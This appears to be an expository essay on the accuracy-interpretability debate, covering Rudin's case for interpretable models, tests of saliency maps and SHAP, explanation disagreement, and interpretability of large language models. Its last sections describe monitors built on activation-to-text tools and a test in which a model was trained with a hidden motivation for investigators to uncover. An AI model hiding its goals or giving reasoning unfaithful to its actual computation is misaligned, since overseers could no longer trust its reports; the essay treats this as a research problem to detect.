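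The comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that a secret questionnaire does no better than three rules, but not that three rules can match a neural network. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that either is accurate enough to justify jailing people. With the three rules, a 19-year-old man with no record can at least see that his age and sex are the reason for the prediction, and dispute it.

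A credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO in 2018 is a better test. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* mentions it as a search for accurate and explainable models. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that the black boxes had no advantage over interpretable models on these data, and her team won one of the prizes with an additive model, the same type as in the pneumonia case. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. She argues that interpretability can therefore improve accuracy, and that researchers miss this benefit when they compare models on a fixed dataset.

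These examples all use tables in which every column means something, such as a person's age or debts, whereas a single pixel means very little by itself. Crook and colleagues note that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language without reaching adequate performance, until neural networks learned their own features. They think some patterns are probably too complex for simple models to learn. People recognise faces easily, but nobody has managed to describe how in terms of pixels.

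For images, Rudin proposes a neural network with an extra layer of prototypes. During training, the network picks out typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then classifies a new photograph by finding parts that resemble the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities for each species. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than explanations added afterwards, and Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they came from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two heads without knowing why it rated them as similar. This makes it much less transparent than a list of three rules.

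Crook and colleagues also argue that finding a good simple model, even if one exists, may take a lot of computation and expert work, and that the same effort could go into investigating the black box. They conclude that accuracy and explainability can conflict when time is fixed, and that more time may improve both. Rudin accepts that interpretable models are harder to build, but she thinks the extra work is a smaller burden than a flawed model when the stakes are high. Crook and colleagues agree with her on that, but they want both approaches to get the same resources before they are compared.

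### Later tests of the trade-off

In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability by measuring both in two areas of public policy. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a short decision tree is easier to understand than a neural network. Bell's team instead gave people tasks such as predicting a model's output or naming its most important input, and asked how well they thought they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off. But the interpretable models weren't reliably easier to understand than the black boxes, and more information about a model sometimes confused people. This is a problem for Rudin's argument, because a model that people can read in principle may not help those who have to use it. The findings don't undermine her point about faithfulness, though, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong.

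Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy on a larger scale, comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. To compare them fairly, they searched widely for each model's best settings, which took 68,500 runs in all. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is good support for Rudin's claim about tables, but it has no bearing on images or text. An additive model may not always perform best, so a hospital would still have to try both kinds on its own records.

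Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had taken a similar position in their 2020 survey. Crook and colleagues list the survey among works that assume the trade-off exists, and its introduction does include that claim. Later in the survey, however, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite Rudin and agree that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the features are good. They think complexity can help when the relationship to be learned is complex, and they hope better explanation methods will reduce the resulting loss of understanding.

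### Secrecy and profit

Rudin blames both researchers' training and the market for the fact that courts and hospitals keep buying black boxes when simple models often do as well. Researchers learn deep learning and not interpretable methods. A company can charge for every COMPAS score because nobody outside can calculate one, but it could hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card. The company is also unaffected by mistakes, such as a typing error that may keep someone in prison years too long. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a secret model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air good when other sources put it at dangerous levels and people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

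The usual defence of secrecy is that people would game a model they could read. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should be hard to game without improving what it measures, so someone who raises their credit score should become a better borrower. But she also says the inputs to a purely predictive model need not cause the outcome. Where they don't, an applicant could change an input without becoming more likely to repay. Her answer works better for the three rules, since nobody can change their age or past offences.

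Companies might also keep their models secret and offer counterfactual explanations, such as by telling a rejected applicant that $1,000 less debt would have got them the loan. Rudin points out that there are usually several such changes, and that the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. Sullivan argues that an explanation limited to things people can change will also leave out race and sex, even if one of them made the biggest difference to the decision.

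### What Rudin concludes, and where the survey stands

Rudin's conclusion is more qualified than her paper's title. The paper is mainly about high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models. She accepts black boxes in research, for instance to find out what accuracy is possible. She says that some high-stakes task might require one, but that she has not come across any in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson say that black boxes should not be used for such decisions "unless absolutely necessary". They list online advertising and handwriting recognition among the low-stakes uses for which the field developed its methods.

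Rudin offers two possible rules for governments. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. She admits that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that anyone may then use. The milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The case for the milder rule is much stronger, because it requires only a comparison and doesn't depend on the Rashomon argument or on explanations being hopeless.

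Adadi and Berrada accept much of what Rudin says about faithfulness, as the warning about surrogates in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* shows, but they don't infer that people should stop using post-hoc explanations. They reject her view of accuracy, at least as a general rule, because they say that an interpretable model loses some predictive power. They leave open how often that loss is large enough to matter. On secrecy, they report the Loomis case but take no position on whether a company should be allowed to sell a secret model when a public one performs as well. They and Rudin both advise using an interpretable model if somebody has already built one that is accurate enough. For a task that looks complicated and that nobody has yet tried to solve with a simple model, Adadi and Berrada would let a hospital start with a black box and explain it afterwards, while Rudin would have it try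 to build an interpretable model first.

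## What tests of post-hoc explanations have found

A hospital can safely start with a black-box model and explain it afterwards only if the explanations are good enough. Since Adadi and Berrada's survey came out, researchers have tested whether explanations match the model, whether different explanation methods agree, and whether explanations help people do anything better.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a correct explanation of a black box to compare with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead damaged the model and checked whether the explanation changed. In one test, they replaced a network's learned connection strengths with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so its saliency maps should change. In the other test, they shuffled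 the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look the same as those of a properly trained network, the maps can't show what either network learned about the images.

The gradient, the simplest kind of map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back from the output. It failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo's team randomised. An engineer couldn't use such a map to find a fault, because a network that had learned nothing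 would produce much the same picture.

The failed maps still looked convincing. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines of objects without a trained model, and a bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. After the top layers were randomized, the pattern of positive and negative scores was almost unrelated to the original, but the bird's shape was still visible.

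Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network, and failing them may also mean less than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and it picked out the right object. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, found that randomising the model changed the maps a great deal, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses, which is more than the test can show.

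SHAP and integrated gradients have mathematical guarantees that simpler methods lack, and many people trust them more for that reason. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two of these guarantees don't help with some of the questions people most often ask. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the prediction. If the user relies only on the scores from a method with both properties, then in the worst case

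chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

A coin toss gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the user can't count on doing better than a coin.

An invented loan model whose only input is income shows why. The baseline applicant earns $20,000 and has a 30% chance of approval, and the actual applicant earns $50,000 and has a 70% chance. Completeness requires income's score to be +40 points, because no other input can account for the difference. But the chance of approval might rise steadily with income, or it might reach 90% at $45,000 and be falling by $50,000. The score is the same in both cases, although a small pay rise would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second.

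The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the case in question and that the baseline includes cases outside that small range. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The result doesn't hold for linear models, and their scores are reliable.

Besides failures in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average, both in theory and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP still shows how a prediction differs from the average one, but people read more into it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, a bank can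 test whether $1,000 more income would help an applicant by changing the income and comparing the model's predictions.

### Agreement

Explanation methods that faithfully answer the same question should roughly agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP or similar methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores weren't comparable between methods. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

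Two methods can differ on all of these points without either making a mistake. Suppose a bank's model calculates a risk score by adding 5 points for each missed payment and 0.2 for each $1,000 of debt, and subtracting 0.1 for each $1,000 of income. A method called gradient × input multiplies each of these weights by the applicant's own figure. For a simple sum like this one, SHAP multiplies the weight by the difference between the applicant and the average applicant, at least if the inputs are independent. With invented numbers:

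| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Gradient × input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | +5 (third) | +2.5 (first) |
| Debt | $40,000 | $30,000 | +8 (first) | +2 (second) |
| Income | $60,000 | $70,000 | −6 (second) | +1 (third) |

No input has the same rank in both columns. Income even counts for the applicant in one column and against the applicant in the other, because one method compares the applicant with somebody who earns nothing and the other with somebody who earns $70,000. Krishna and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that the two methods have in common. For *k* = 2 it is ½ here, since only debt is in both top twos. Rank agreement also requires the shared input to have the same rank, so it is 0.

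Researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. On data about 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, with seven inputs each, the methods agreed fairly well about which inputs were in the top five and less well about their order. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be identical) when the inputs were large patches of the picture, but two gradient methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. How much methods disagree evidently depends a lot on how many inputs there are and how they are divided up.

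In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, and 14 said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of those 14, seven relied on personal rules such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The group is small, but their habits are worrying. Another common reason for choosing an explanation was that it matched the participant's intuition. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who followed that rule would have rejected the explanation that revealed the fault, which was that asthma lowered the risk.

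*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. It treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust, and takes no position on the value of the explanations. Data scientists wouldn't have to choose between explanations that agree, but those explanations could still be wrong.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. The argument starts from the Rashomon set. If debt and monthly repayments rise and fall together, one accurate model may rely mainly on debt and another, equally accurate, on repayments. A ranking faithful to each model must reverse when the bank switches models, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The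 bank could avoid this by leaving the two inputs unranked. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

This also complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models. An applicant can read an interpretable model and see that it refused them because of their debt, but an equally accurate model might have refused them because of their repayments.

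### Usefulness to people

An explanation is useful if it helps people do a task better, such as predicting what the model will do or noticing when it is wrong. A controlled study compares people who get the explanation with people who don't. Results have often been disappointing. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. They also cite Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists didn't understand the leading interpretability tools well and couldn't use them effectively for debugging. Other studies they mention show that a biased model's explanations can look harmless and may fool experts.

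Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253 papers. After setting aside 16 that were off topic, they read the rest and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested their explanations on people.

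The true share is probably higher, because a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in its title or abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be only 7%. They also cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated explanations with users. The two results are compatible because Nauta's papers came from a more selective group, and in both groups most papers had not tested their explanations with users.

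The 5% figure from Adadi and Berrada's survey is the share of papers that evaluate explanations by any means, including calculations that involve no people, and it comes from a much smaller collection. The two figures therefore aren't comparable, and the drop from 5% to 0.7% doesn't mean researchers have become less careful.

The studies that do exist are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many papers tested students on tools meant for doctors or pilots, and some used only two or three experts. Many only asked people whether they thought the output was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously bad alternative. Some papers skipped human tests because their models were explainable by design. Suh and colleagues don't accept this excuse, and Andrew Bell's finding that interpretable models weren't reliably easier to understand suggests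 they are right.

### Finding faults, and explaining large language models

Post-hoc explanations are easier to defend when developers use them, because developers, unlike most patients or defendants, can check them. With Rudin's X-ray network, an engineer could cover the word "portable" and run the network again. If the explanation were wrong, the engineer would lose only an hour.

The other defence is that some tasks have no interpretable model of equal ability. Producing text is the hardest case for Rudin. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have billions of connections, and no short list of rules comes close to what they can do. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to build more transparent ones. One design, the concept bottleneck, makes the model calculate its answer from concepts that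 people can name. A strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards anything the concepts don't cover. Newer versions add a side channel for the remainder, so part of the calculation bypasses the readable concepts.

The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths) from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 tests of saliency maps, is the last author. The team first labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad ones like sports to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting. Just before the output, the model calculates a score for each possible token *y*:

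score(*y*) = sum of the contributions of the concepts + remainder

This is close to the additive model for pneumonia, with concepts instead of age and blood pressure. A reader can see how much each concept added to the choice of a word, and changing a concept changes the output. The remainder shows how much the concepts don't explain.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison mixes the effect of interpretability with the effect of less training, so the company's scaling experiments are better evidence. The company trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, but the reduction didn't grow with scale, and the larger models matched the human concepts more closely. At least for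 this kind of interpretability, the trade-off with performance seems modest.

But Steerling-8B is much less transparent than a rule list, because a large ordinary network still computes how active each concept is, and nobody can follow that computation. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable, and they warn that a concept can carry hidden information, as when "sports" also encodes gender. It is also doubtful that the model can be corrected through its concepts. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tested Steerling-8B alongside an ordinary language model, concluded that methods of this kind can't correct errors even when a model's internal representations are nearly perfect.

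For the most capable language models, developers therefore still depend on post-hoc methods. The simplest is to read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Norvig saw the same weakness in people's accounts of their decisions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves developers less to read. His team at Anthropic had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 he announced a shift towards safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

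Lindsey says that turning a model's internal activity into text is working better, and that the company already runs monitors based on such tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one of these tools. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. One copy of the model learns to describe these numbers in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

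The tool has helped developers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. In a controlled test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators without access to the training data identified the motivation only 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, but less than 3% of the time with other tools.

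The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. That kind of mistake is easy to catch, but a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to spot. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. A good reconstruction shows that the description captured information in the activations, but not that the model used that information to produce its answer, which is what Rudin would want to know. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

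Ordinary networks may be easier to read than most researchers have assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that most units in large models have functions that people can understand. He reports that in one type of image network, ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily understood units in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%. If he is right, these networks are closer to what Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call decomposable, meaning that each part makes sense separately. They would still be far from simulatable, since nobody could work through billions of connections by hand to check a single answer.
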